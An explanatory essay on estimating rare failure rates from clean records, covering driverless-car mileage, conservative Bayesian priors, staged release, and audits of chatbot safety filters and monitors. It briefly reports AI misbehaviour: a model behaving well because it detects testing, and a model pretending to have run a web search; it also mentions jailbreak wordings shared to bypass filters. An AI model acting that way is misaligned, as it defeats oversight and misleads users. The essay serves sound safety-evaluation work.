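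Clean tests of a system's components can still support a weaker claim about the system without assuming that the components fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound of this kind. If a system fails only when two components both fail, and each has passed 1,000 tests, the bound on the system's failure probability is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Multiplying the components' separate bounds would give 0.0009%, which is more than 160 times lower but assumes independent failures.

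### How far a driverless car would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Their benchmark rate was the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

3.0 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

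without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to 435 million miles.

They also calculated the distance needed to measure the rate to within 20%, and the distance needed to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. At the distances in the last row of the table, a car whose rate really is 20% lower has an 80% chance of passing.

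| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the rate at the human level, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The comparison takes about 40 times as many miles as the failure-free test because it has to distinguish two similar death rates. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 43. The difference is 11, but a count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6 (the square root of 43) by chance. If the car's count is exactly average, a difference of 11 is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer. The car therefore has only a 50% chance of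 passing at 5 billion miles, and it needs 11 billion for an 80% chance.

Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance needed to show it, so showing that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles. The failure-free test takes 275 million miles, but a car that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of driving that far without a death.

Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because they are calculated as if the fatality rate for human drivers were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it may keep changing while the cars are being tested.

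### Do driverless cars need so many miles?

One objection to this argument is that its focus is on the rarest outcome. Minor crashes, injuries and deaths are related, so a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones. Developers could therefore learn most of what they need from a few million miles of driving. Another objection is that a driverless car's failure rate isn't constant, because the developer can correct a fault in every car as soon as it appears in one, or take the whole fleet off the road.

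Counting milder events can reduce the miles needed to show a safety improvement. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing a 20% reduction in injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles needed to show the same reduction in deaths. But estimating the death rate from the injury rate requires an assumption about the number of injuries per death. Human drivers in the US cause about 71 reported injuries per death. Suppose a driverless car halves the injury rate to 38.5 per 100 million miles, but its crashes are more severe, with only 30 injuries per death. Its death rate is then 1.28 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

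The ratio of deaths to injuries could plausibly differ between software and human drivers because they fail in different ways. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, according to figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, and it doesn't impair software. Software may instead fail to recognise an unusual obstacle at high speed, which would happen rarely but could easily kill someone. Injury data are strong evidence about injuries but only some evidence about deaths, so confirming the ratio requires a record of deaths.

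The argument about fixes depends on whether updates ever make the car worse. If they never do, the current failure rate is no higher than the average since launch, so the developer can count all the old miles and still get a conservative upper bound on the failure rate. If an update can introduce a serious fault, the old miles may make the car seem safer than it is, and the fault can spread to every car as quickly as a fix would. The investigation that followed Waymo's school-bus recall is a reason for caution.

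Taking a fleet off the road limits the number of people a fault can harm. Having that option may justify allowing the cars on the road with less evidence, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about their failure rate.

### What changes with millions of cases a day

Butler and Finelli wrote about systems that existed in small numbers, and Kalra and Paddock wrote when Google's whole test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Software services now accumulate exposure much faster. Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit for pre-release testing. At a million requests a day, the invented filter handles that many in less than two and a half hours, and it would reach the 3 billion cases needed for a bound of one in a billion after about eight years. A service with 100 million requests a day would need a month.

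Driverless fleets have also grown, and a later section examines their mileage. If the 4,488 cars in Waymo's later recall each drove eight hours a day at 25 mph, together they would cover 275 million miles in about ten months.

People usually notice a fatal car crash, but they may not notice a dangerous request that a filter has passed, so only the requests that somebody has checked count towards n. Suppose reviewers read 200 randomly chosen passed requests every day for a year and find nothing dangerous. The filter has handled 365 million requests, but the reviewers have read only 73,000, which gives an upper bound of about 41 misses a day.

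### How clustering shrinks the sample

In a large service, many cases could also fail for the same reason. Every copy of the filter runs the same model, so if one person finds a wording that gets past it and posts it online, hundreds of others can use it. Cars in the same city drive through the same storm. Failures from such causes arrive in bursts, so the operator should count possible bursts instead of possible failures.

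Suppose each burst contains k failures on average. A failure rate of p per case then means p/k bursts per case. If the bursts are independent and none has occurred in n cases, the rule of three applies to the rate of bursts:

p ÷ k ≤ 3 ÷ n, so p ≤ 3k ÷ n

The effective sample size is n/k. The table applies this to three days of the filter's traffic, or 3 million requests, supposing reviewers could somehow confirm that none was a miss.

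| Average failures in a burst | Effective sample | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When some failures have occurred, the operator can measure the clustering. A standard formula from survey statistics applies to cases that come in groups of m, such as requests from the same user:

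effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail or succeed together. If a sample has 10,000 reviewed requests, 100 from each of 100 users, they give as much evidence as about 1,700 independent requests when ρ is only 0.05, and as much as 100 when ρ is 1.

A record with no failures contains no information about k or ρ. The operator has to estimate them by considering what could go wrong, including a shared cause that may affect every case at once. Kaur gives the extreme example of a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Testing it on more prompts then adds little evidence about how it behaves in use, because all the results have that same cause.

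Software updates are a more ordinary shared cause of failures. If the filter's developers updated it 12 times in a year and no update caused a serious failure, the sample for judging the next update is 12, no matter how many millions of requests the filter handled between updates. The 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next update causes a serious failure is 22%.

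## What prior evidence and staged release can add

The exposures in the last section are so large because they were calculated as if operation were the only evidence. Developers also have evidence from before release, such as simulations, checks of individual components and experience with similar systems. If an assessor can use this evidence to defend a strong enough belief in the system's reliability, the failure-free exposure needed can fall to about a quarter of what operation alone would require.

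### Combining a record with earlier evidence

A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before any operation. The record then updates it. For two competing claims, A and B, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if A is true ÷ chance of the record if B is true)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a system fails once in 10,000 cases and a 10% chance that it fails once in 1,000, so the odds favor the lower rate by 9 to 1. A run of 830 cases without a failure has a 92% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 44% chance at the higher one. Seeing such a run raises the odds to about 19 to 1, or a 95% chance that the lower rate is correct.

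This 95% is the probability that the system is good enough, given the record and the prior. In the rule of three, 95% meant instead that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record.

In practice the failure rate could have any value, so a full prior is a curve over all possible values. Assessors often choose a curve that is easy to calculate with. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) notes that even regulatory documents suggest doing this. But a curve chosen for convenience may imply beliefs the assessor never held.

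For example, suppose the target is a failure rate of at most p, and the assessor can defend only the claim that there is a 90% chance that the rate is at most p/10. Only one exponential curve fits that claim. On this curve, the chance that the rate exceeds a given value falls tenfold with every further p/10, so the chance that it exceeds p is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The assessor left a 10% chance that the rate was above p/10 and had no view on how far above it might be. Yet assuming an exponential curve implies near certainty that the system meets the target, before it has handled any cases.

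A long record with many failures would correct a poor choice of curve, but safety-critical systems usually have few or no failures on record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a record may not correct the choice.

### The least favourable prior

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, rather than choosing a full prior distribution. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, they use the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

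Take the same statement, a 90% chance that the rate is at most p/10. Within that 90%, the least favourable rate is p/10 itself, because a clean record is less likely there than at any lower rate. The other 10% could lie anywhere above p/10. Rates between p/10 and p would meet the target, and a clean record would soon rule out rates far above p. The least favourable position is just above p, where the system fails the target but can still easily produce a clean record. After n cases without a failure,

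confidence = 0.9 × e^(−np/10) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−np/10) + 0.1 × e^(−np))

Setting this to 95% gives

e^(0.9np) = 19 ÷ 9

n = ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (0.9p) ≈ 0.83 ÷ p

The rule of three requires 3 ÷ p failure-free miles or cases to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. At the human fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 76 million. For a target of 1 failure in 1,000 cases, it falls from 3,000 cases to 830.

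Zhao and colleagues prove that a prior with two such points is always the least favourable for this kind of belief. Their example sets the goal at a hundredth of the human rate, for which the same formula gives 69 million miles. Making the goal ten times stricter therefore reduces the requirement by only 7 million miles. The strength of the belief matters much more. With 10% confidence that the system meets the goal, instead of 90%, the requirement is 476 million miles, well above the 275 million needed with no prior.

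Most of the final confidence comes from the prior. The assessor was already 90% sure that the car was ten times safer than people, and 76 million miles without a death raised that only to 95%. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the original goal. An assessor who started with a belief about p/10 has no basis for claiming a lower rate, however long the clean record.

### When failures occur

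After a failure, a favorable prior makes it harder to demonstrate safety. Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed for 95% confidence after one death and after 43 deaths, with a different target in each case. They compared a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely with their own method, which started from 90% confidence in a failure rate a hundredth of the human rate.

| Record | Target, deaths per 100 million miles | All rates equally likely | Conservative method |
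|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 0.41 | 1.15 billion miles | 3.88 billion miles |
| 43 deaths | 0.87 | 6.4 billion miles | 78.9 billion miles |

The reason is that once failures are possible, the method needs a second belief, a floor below which the rate cannot go. Zhao and colleagues set it at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. With a clean record, the least favourable place for the 90% probability was the goal, but after a death it is the floor. A car that good would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not that good.

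In the worked case, one death raises the requirement from 76 million miles to about 1.56 billion. If the floor were one death in 10¹² miles, the requirement after that death would be about 920 million miles, and without a prior it would be 435 million. Nobody could measure either floor by driving, so an assessor who has seen a failure should report results for several floors.

### Doubts about independence

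All these figures treat cases as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor assign a probability to the cases being dependent. Their model uses the overall failure rate and the probability that a case fails if the previous one did. If that second probability is 100%, the system either fails every time or never fails, so a million successes are no more informative than one.

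Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one example, the target failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the system passes all 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor has a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

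A longer clean record can even reduce confidence. If the same 0.35% doubt is added to the worked case, with its target of 1 in 1,000, confidence rises to 99.3% after about 5,500 clean cases and then declines, falling below 95% after about 26,000. By then even a system that fails once in 10,000 cases would probably have failed at least once, so it becomes more likely that something is preventing failures from appearing. The cases might all be easy, or the people checking them might not recognise a failure. Reviewers who read 100 of the chatbot filter's passed requests a day would reach 26,000 in about nine months.

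A few failures can remove this particular doubt, because a system that fails once and then runs correctly for a long time cannot be one that always fails or never does. Salako and Zhao find that in some circumstances confidence after a few failures eventually approaches 100%, although this takes far more cases. For a simple system that might contain no faults, such as some nuclear shutdown software, a longer clean record never reduces confidence. They do not think anyone can expect this of software that drives a car.

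These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that a long clean record is ordinarily a bad sign. They show what else the assessor has to establish. With the filter, for instance, the operator could add known dangerous requests to the reviewers' pile and count how many the reviewers recognise.

### Records that omit the type of failure

Operating records also leave out details. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine logs that count failures without recording their type. Their example is a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

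The omission makes no difference when there are no failures, but it can make a large difference after one. Suppose the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in at most about one decision in 9 billion, and the monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. If the log does not give the type, roughly 10 billion further correct decisions restore the assessor's confidence. If the log gives the type, it takes about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

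An assessor with a more detailed log needs more evidence because the assessment uses the least favourable prior. An assessor who knows that the failure was a missed danger has to consider that a good monitor might make almost no errors of that type, in which case the miss strongly suggests a bad monitor. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred cannot draw that inference and ends up less cautious. In the extreme case, the assessor has a lower bound on the total failure rate but none on the rate of each type. A good monitor might then never miss a danger, so after one miss no amount of correct operation restores any confidence.

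Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible mix of failure types and using the lowest. Two failures of unknown type require three calculations. The factor of 1,000 depends on their floor of one in 10¹⁵ for each type, so it is better evidence that the omission can matter than of how much it will matter for a real car.

They also assume that somebody can tell whether each decision was right. An intervention can change the outcome, as with the sepsis alert, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation. The calculations do not include the uncertainty in that reconstruction.

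### Staged release

Driverless-car companies commonly start with a small fleet and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this *confidence bootstrapping*. A moderate belief in the car's safety justifies a small amount of driving, the clean record from that driving strengthens the belief, and the stronger belief justifies more driving.

The small fleet limits the harm if the belief is wrong. Suppose a car's true rate is one death per million miles, nearly 100 times the human rate. If each car drives 200 miles a day, a fleet of 50 would cause one death every 100 days on average, while a fleet of 9,600 would cause about two a day.

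To decide how fast to expand, Bishop and colleagues ask a more modest question than whether the car has met its long-term target. They ask how likely a mishap is in the next period of operation. The *confidence horizon* is the amount of further operation before that risk reaches an accepted limit. If the assessor starts with a 90% belief that the failure rate is at most ε, then after n clean miles the risk over the next m miles is

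risk = 1 − (0.9 × e^(−ε(n+m)) + 0.1 × e^(−x(n+m))) ÷ (0.9 × e^(−εn) + 0.1 × e^(−xn))

Here x is the mishap rate for the doubtful 10%, and the assessor chooses the value of x that makes the risk highest. When ε is very small, the risk of a mishap is at most 2.6% over another n miles and at most 4.9% over another 3n miles. Littlewood and Strigini, calculating from a clean record alone, got a 50% risk over another n miles.

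The following schedule uses this formula with ε set to a tenth of the human fatality rate. Each stage lasts 100 days and covers three times the total miles driven before it. The company stops expanding if anyone dies.

| Stage | Cars | Miles in the stage | Highest risk of a death | Same risk with human drivers | Confidence afterwards that the car is at least as safe as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
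| 1 | 50 | 1 million | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 150 | 3 million | 5% | 3% | 90% |
| 3 | 600 | 12 million | 6% | 12% | 91% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 48 million | 10% | 41% | 94% |
| 5 | 9,600 | 192 million | 23% | 88% | 99% |

The last column hardly changes during the first three stages, because 16 million miles are far too few to test a death rate. But they are enough to rule out a very dangerous car, which keeps the risk of the next stage low. From the third stage onwards, the highest risk is below that of human drivers over the same distance. By the fifth stage, most of the remaining risk comes from the number of miles driven, since even a car ten times safer than a human driver will eventually kill someone.

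The first stage has no earlier operating record to reduce the assessor's 10% doubt, so its risk includes all of that doubt. Authorities usually require human safety drivers during road tests. The drivers reduce the risk but also weaken the evidence, because the record covers the car and its driver together.

The size of the fleet determines how long each allowance lasts. After the first million miles, the next 3 million would take the original 50 cars 300 days, but 150 cars would drive them in 100 days. A company that expands faster than the schedule reaches its confidence horizon sooner and must then accept a higher risk or pause.

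An assessor can't reuse the least favourable prior from the earlier calculation, which put the doubtful 10% just above the human rate. In the second stage, the least favourable rate is about one death per 2 million miles. That is low enough that a system could, by luck, drive the first million miles without a death, and high enough to make a death likely in the next 3 million. Reusing the earlier prior would give a calculated second-stage risk of 0.6% instead of 5%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

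### Evidence across software updates

The schedule assumes that the software stays unchanged for 500 days, but no driverless-car company is likely to go that long without changing it. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two versions of a car. The assessor also states how likely they think it is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. The table shows how many clean miles the new version needs for 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident that it met the goal of a hundredth of the human death rate.

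| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The old version's record therefore counts in full only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. If the assessor is 80% confident of that, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million that the old one needed from the start. This is because the assessor must judge the new version using a weaker belief about how the two versions compare, instead of the direct 90% confidence they had that the old version met its goal.

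More driving by the old version increases confidence in the new version only up to a point. If the old version drives a very long distance without a death, the most likely explanation is that it was exceptionally safe. The new version could then be much worse and still be consistent with everything the assessor has seen. The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city, where the roads are different instead of the software.

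Regulators already accept informal arguments of this kind. Medical devices can qualify as "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, and European railways have a similar rule. For a learned system, Zhao and colleagues suggest simulator tests before each release, libraries of old cases that every new version must pass, and perhaps limits on how developers may retrain the model. They do not show that any of these would justify 99%. A history of harmless updates is also weak support. After twelve in a row, the upper bound on the chance that the next one causes a serious failure was still 22%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 300. Regulators' doubts about Waymo's school-bus recall suggest that even a correction aimed at one known fault is hard to vouch for.

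Zhao and colleagues also reject extending a falling trend in failures to the latest version, because an update can make a system worse and the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure. The problem is more acute after a fatal crash, since the redesign that follows could make the earlier data obsolete, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

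### Where the 90% comes from

The main objection to all of this is that nobody may have good grounds for the starting 90%. The worked case is sensitive to it:

| Starting confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human one | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence in the human rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

An assessor with only 50% confidence would do no better than with the rule of three.

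Zhao and colleagues would set the figure at the share of similar systems with similar checks that proved safe after long use, then lower it somewhat for caution. Few driverless cars have been in use long enough to supply such a record. Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that stops the car and has no learned parts, because engineers know how to verify conventional software. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful about this for cars on public roads. Some hazards are hard to detect, and a monitor's effectiveness depends on which mistakes the particular car makes, so nobody can establish it separately from the car.

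Thorough assessments have also been badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Strigini (2025) gives an example of how such errors affect risk. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% were wrongly certified and have one in 100. A flight on a new model then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, and almost all of that risk comes from the wrongly certified models.

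Strigini replies that uneventful operation under strict monitoring reduces this risk. With his figures, 1,000 flights without an accident would lower it to about 1.5 in 10 million. If the bad models could have any accident rate, the worst case would be a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the same 1,000 flights would lower the risk only to about 1 in 25,000. That is still a large improvement on certification alone.

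This defends staged release better than it defends the 76 million miles. If a company has no good reason to start at 90%, the 95% it claims after 76 million clean miles is no better founded. A more sceptical assessor can use the same method in a staged release and expand more slowly. Someone who starts at 50% and accepts a 5% risk of a death in each early stage can increase the total miles by about a fifth each time, whereas the schedule above quadruples them.

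## Finding rare failures in a large volume of cases

All these calculations need a count of failures. To count the chatbot filter's misses, somebody has to find them among the day's other traffic.

The filter passes about 999,000 requests a day, of which 10 are misses. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the passed requests at random each day find one miss every 100 days on average. To find one a day, they would have to read about 100,000 requests daily, which takes more than 800 hours at 30 seconds each. Random review is useful because every passed request has the same chance of selection, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what a miss looks like.

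### Reading the most suspicious cases first

In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the cases into groups and decides how many to read from each. Suppose a second, slower model gives every passed request a danger score, and the 1,000 highest-scoring requests each day include five of that day's ten misses. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find those five. They also read 1,000 requests chosen at random from the other 998,000.

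Suppose they find nothing in this second group in 100 days. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its miss rate is 3 ÷ 100,000, and

998,000 × 3 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 30 misses a day

Five misses a day fall outside the top 1,000, and reviewers have a 61% chance of finding none of them in 100 days. If they find none, the operator cannot tell whether the filter misses 5 requests a day or 35, even though reviewers are catching half of all the misses. A better score would not lower that upper bound, because even if it put all ten daily misses in the top 1,000, the operator could confirm this only by reading low-scoring requests.

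To estimate the total, the operator can use *inverse-probability weighting*, the method that Feng and colleagues apply to untreated patients:

estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 ÷ (chance that reviewers would read that request)

Reviewers read all of the top 1,000 requests but only one in 998 of the rest, so each miss they find in the top group counts as one and each miss they find in the rest counts as 998. Over 100 days, they find 500 misses in the top group. If they find none in the rest, the estimate is 5 misses a day. If they find one (a 30% chance), the estimate rises to 15, and if they find two, it rises to 25. The estimate is right on average, but an audit of this size cannot produce the true figure of 10.

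The table compares three ways to spend 2,000 reviews a day for 100 days. The last column is the standard deviation of the estimate.

| Requests read each day | Misses found in 100 days | Typical error in the estimate, misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 2 | 7.1 |
| The top 1,000, and 1,000 at random from the rest | 500 | 7.1 |
| 60 at random from the top 1,000, and 1,940 from the rest | 31 | 5.1 |

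The second plan finds 250 times as many misses as the first but does not measure the total any more precisely. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from low-scoring requests, so an operator who only wanted to measure the miss rate would devote 97% of reviews to them. An operator who also wants examples to correct will prefer something closer to the second plan.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

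The positive predictive value of a detector (PPV), the share of its warnings that are correct, depends on how common the event is:

PPV = θr ÷ (θr + (1 − θ)f)

Here θ is again the share of cases that are dangerous, and r and f are the shares of dangerous and harmless cases that the detector flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares finding rare dangerous cases to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 (θ = 0.0001). If a test is right for 99% of the sick (r = 0.99) and 99% of the healthy (f = 0.01), then among a million people it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are not, so fewer than 1% of its positive results are correct.

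*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector of this kind on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The detector was a language-model judge that looked for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinicians who could not see the judge's answers read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such signs in six. The judge had flagged all six and 5 of the other 594, so its PPV was 6 ÷ 11, or 55%. The other rows of the table apply the same error rates to rarer events.

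| How common the event is | PPV |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (as measured) | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% |

The last row is about the rate of misses among the requests that the filter passes. At that rate, reviewers would read roughly 840 flagged requests for each real miss, compared with 100,000 if they read requests at random. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

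The number of flags can also change when the traffic does. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set seven monitors to flag 1% of the harmless requests from one public collection of chats. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of requests from another. At a million requests a day, that would raise the number of flags from 10,000 to as many as 36,000. Reading a fixed number of top-scoring requests keeps the workload constant, although the share of misses among them may change.

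### When people check only the flagged cases

*Verification bias* arises when people confirm outcomes mainly for the cases that a detector has flagged. Suppose the filter's reviewers read only the 1,000 passed requests that the second score ranks highest. They know of 990 dangerous requests that the filter blocked and five that it missed, so its miss rate appears to be 5 ÷ 995, or 0.5%, when the true rate is 1%. If the filter began to miss a new kind of dangerous request that the second score also ranks low, the apparent rate would not change.

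The main audit of Ash had this limitation. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot should offer crisis resources, such as a helpline number, and a separate classifier should display a banner with similar information. Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, and ran the judge four times on each. Clinicians then read the 344 conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed.

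The clinicians confirmed signs of risk in 80 of these conversations. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 and failed to do so in the other three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In September, one flag in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians. That was more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three flags.

The paper reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate is 3.8%. Among all 20,000 conversations it is 0.015%, but only if the judge flagged every failure.

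The random sample of 600 checks that condition. It contained no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.5%, or 100 failures in 20,000 conversations. Stamatis and colleagues also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures, which they get by dividing the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity. That sensitivity was six out of six in the random sample, with a lower confidence limit of 54%. But the chatbot had responded properly in all six of those conversations, so they are weak evidence of how often the judge notices conversations that the chatbot handles badly, which may be harder for both the judge and the chatbot. The bound of 100 is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the judge.

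The researchers acknowledge that a sample of this size cannot reveal very rare failures. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and they could study only users who had agreed to share their data. Even so, the blinded random sample makes this audit more informative than one limited to flagged conversations.

### Mistakes by the reviewers

A reviewer's false alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of rare misses. Suppose reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 1,000 as dangerous. The daily random sample of low-scoring requests would then contain about one false miss, which counts as 998 misses in the estimate. The operator would estimate about 1,000 misses a day instead of 10, so a second reviewer must confirm every miss found in that sample. If the second reviewer made mistakes at the same rate but independently, false misses would add only about one a day to the estimate, but in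 practice an ambiguous request is likely to mislead both reviewers.

Reviewers disagree more on some questions than on others. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. In the Ash audit, two psychologists had the easier task of judging whether a conversation showed signs of risk and whether the chatbot had offered resources. They agreed on 332 of 343 conversations (97%), and a third settled the other 11.

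A high rate of agreement is weak evidence when almost every case is harmless, because two reviewers who each marked a random 1% of requests as dangerous would agree on 98% of them. The agreement rate for Ash is better evidence because about 23% of the conversations the psychologists read were confirmed cases, and two people guessing at that rate would agree only 64% of the time.

Agreement between reviewers also can't reveal the misses they all overlook. To measure these, an operator can plant known dangerous requests in the reviewers' pile without telling them which. If reviewers recognise 80 of 100 planted requests, the operator divides the number of real misses found by 0.8 to estimate the true total. The upper bound on unseen misses rises in the same way, from 30 a day to 37. With only 100 planted cases, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

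Planted cases have to resemble the real misses. Requests that the filter blocked may be more obvious than the dangerous ones it passed, so planting them could make the reviewers seem better than they are. Planting only a few cases also helps, since reviewers who expect a dangerous request on every page may read more carefully than usual.

Developers test automated reviewers on known cases too. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports how OpenAI's model judges scored on a set drawn from real traffic and from testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Bad behaviour was more common in the set than in ordinary traffic. More capable judges did better, mainly because they found more problems. A judge's recall on such a set can carry over to live traffic if the problems are similar, but its PPV will be lower there because problems are rarer.

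### Estimating what two searches both missed

If two searches look for the same failures, their overlap gives an estimate of how many both have missed. The method is called *capture–recapture* because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals caught on one day and see what share of a later catch has marks. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ failures, and m failures appear in both,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

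Suppose that over 100 days the filter misses 1,000 dangerous requests. Reviewers of the top-scoring requests find 500, reports from the public reveal 60, and 30 are in both sets. The reviewers found half of the misses that the public reported, so the operator infers that they found half of all misses:

500 × 60 ÷ 30 = 1,000

Chance alone could easily put the overlap anywhere between 22 and 38, which would give estimates from about 1,360 down to 790.

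A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the searches are independent, meaning that a failure found by one search is no more likely than other failures to be found by the second. But some failures are easier to notice, so both searches tend to find them. If the reviewers had also found 48 of the 60 publicly reported misses, the estimate would fall to 625, although the true total is still 1,000. With only two searches, the operator cannot tell from the counts whether they are independent.

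Automated safeguards for chatbots seem to overlap in this way. All seven monitors in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 6.4. Take a ratio of 3, which is near the middle. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a monitor flags 540 of those (60%) and 20 of the 100 that the model answers (20%). The formula gives

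900 × 560 ÷ 540 ≈ 933

The two safeguards have caught 920 different requests between them, so the operator would conclude that about 13 escaped both, but the real number is 80. Capture–recapture is therefore more useful as a rough lower estimate than as evidence that few failures remain.

### How developers review live traffic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have both published counts from live conversations. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates don't measure how often ChatGPT failed these users.

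In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model checked the last response in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, it found fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 responses and unsafe help with self-harm in about 4.

They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour not listed in advance, and calculated how rare one could be before they were likely to overlook it. In a sample of 700,000 conversations, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 should appear about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4's live traffic. This rules out new problems more common than once in 35,000 only if the search detects anything that appears at least 10 times, which the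 researchers assumed. Their evidence is one earlier discovery, in which a model used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That behaviour occurred in GPT-5.4 at about 12 times the threshold rate, so it was a fairly easy test. The invented filter's misses would appear only about seven times in a sample of this size.

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. They suggest stratified sampling with a correction for the bias, but leave it to future work.

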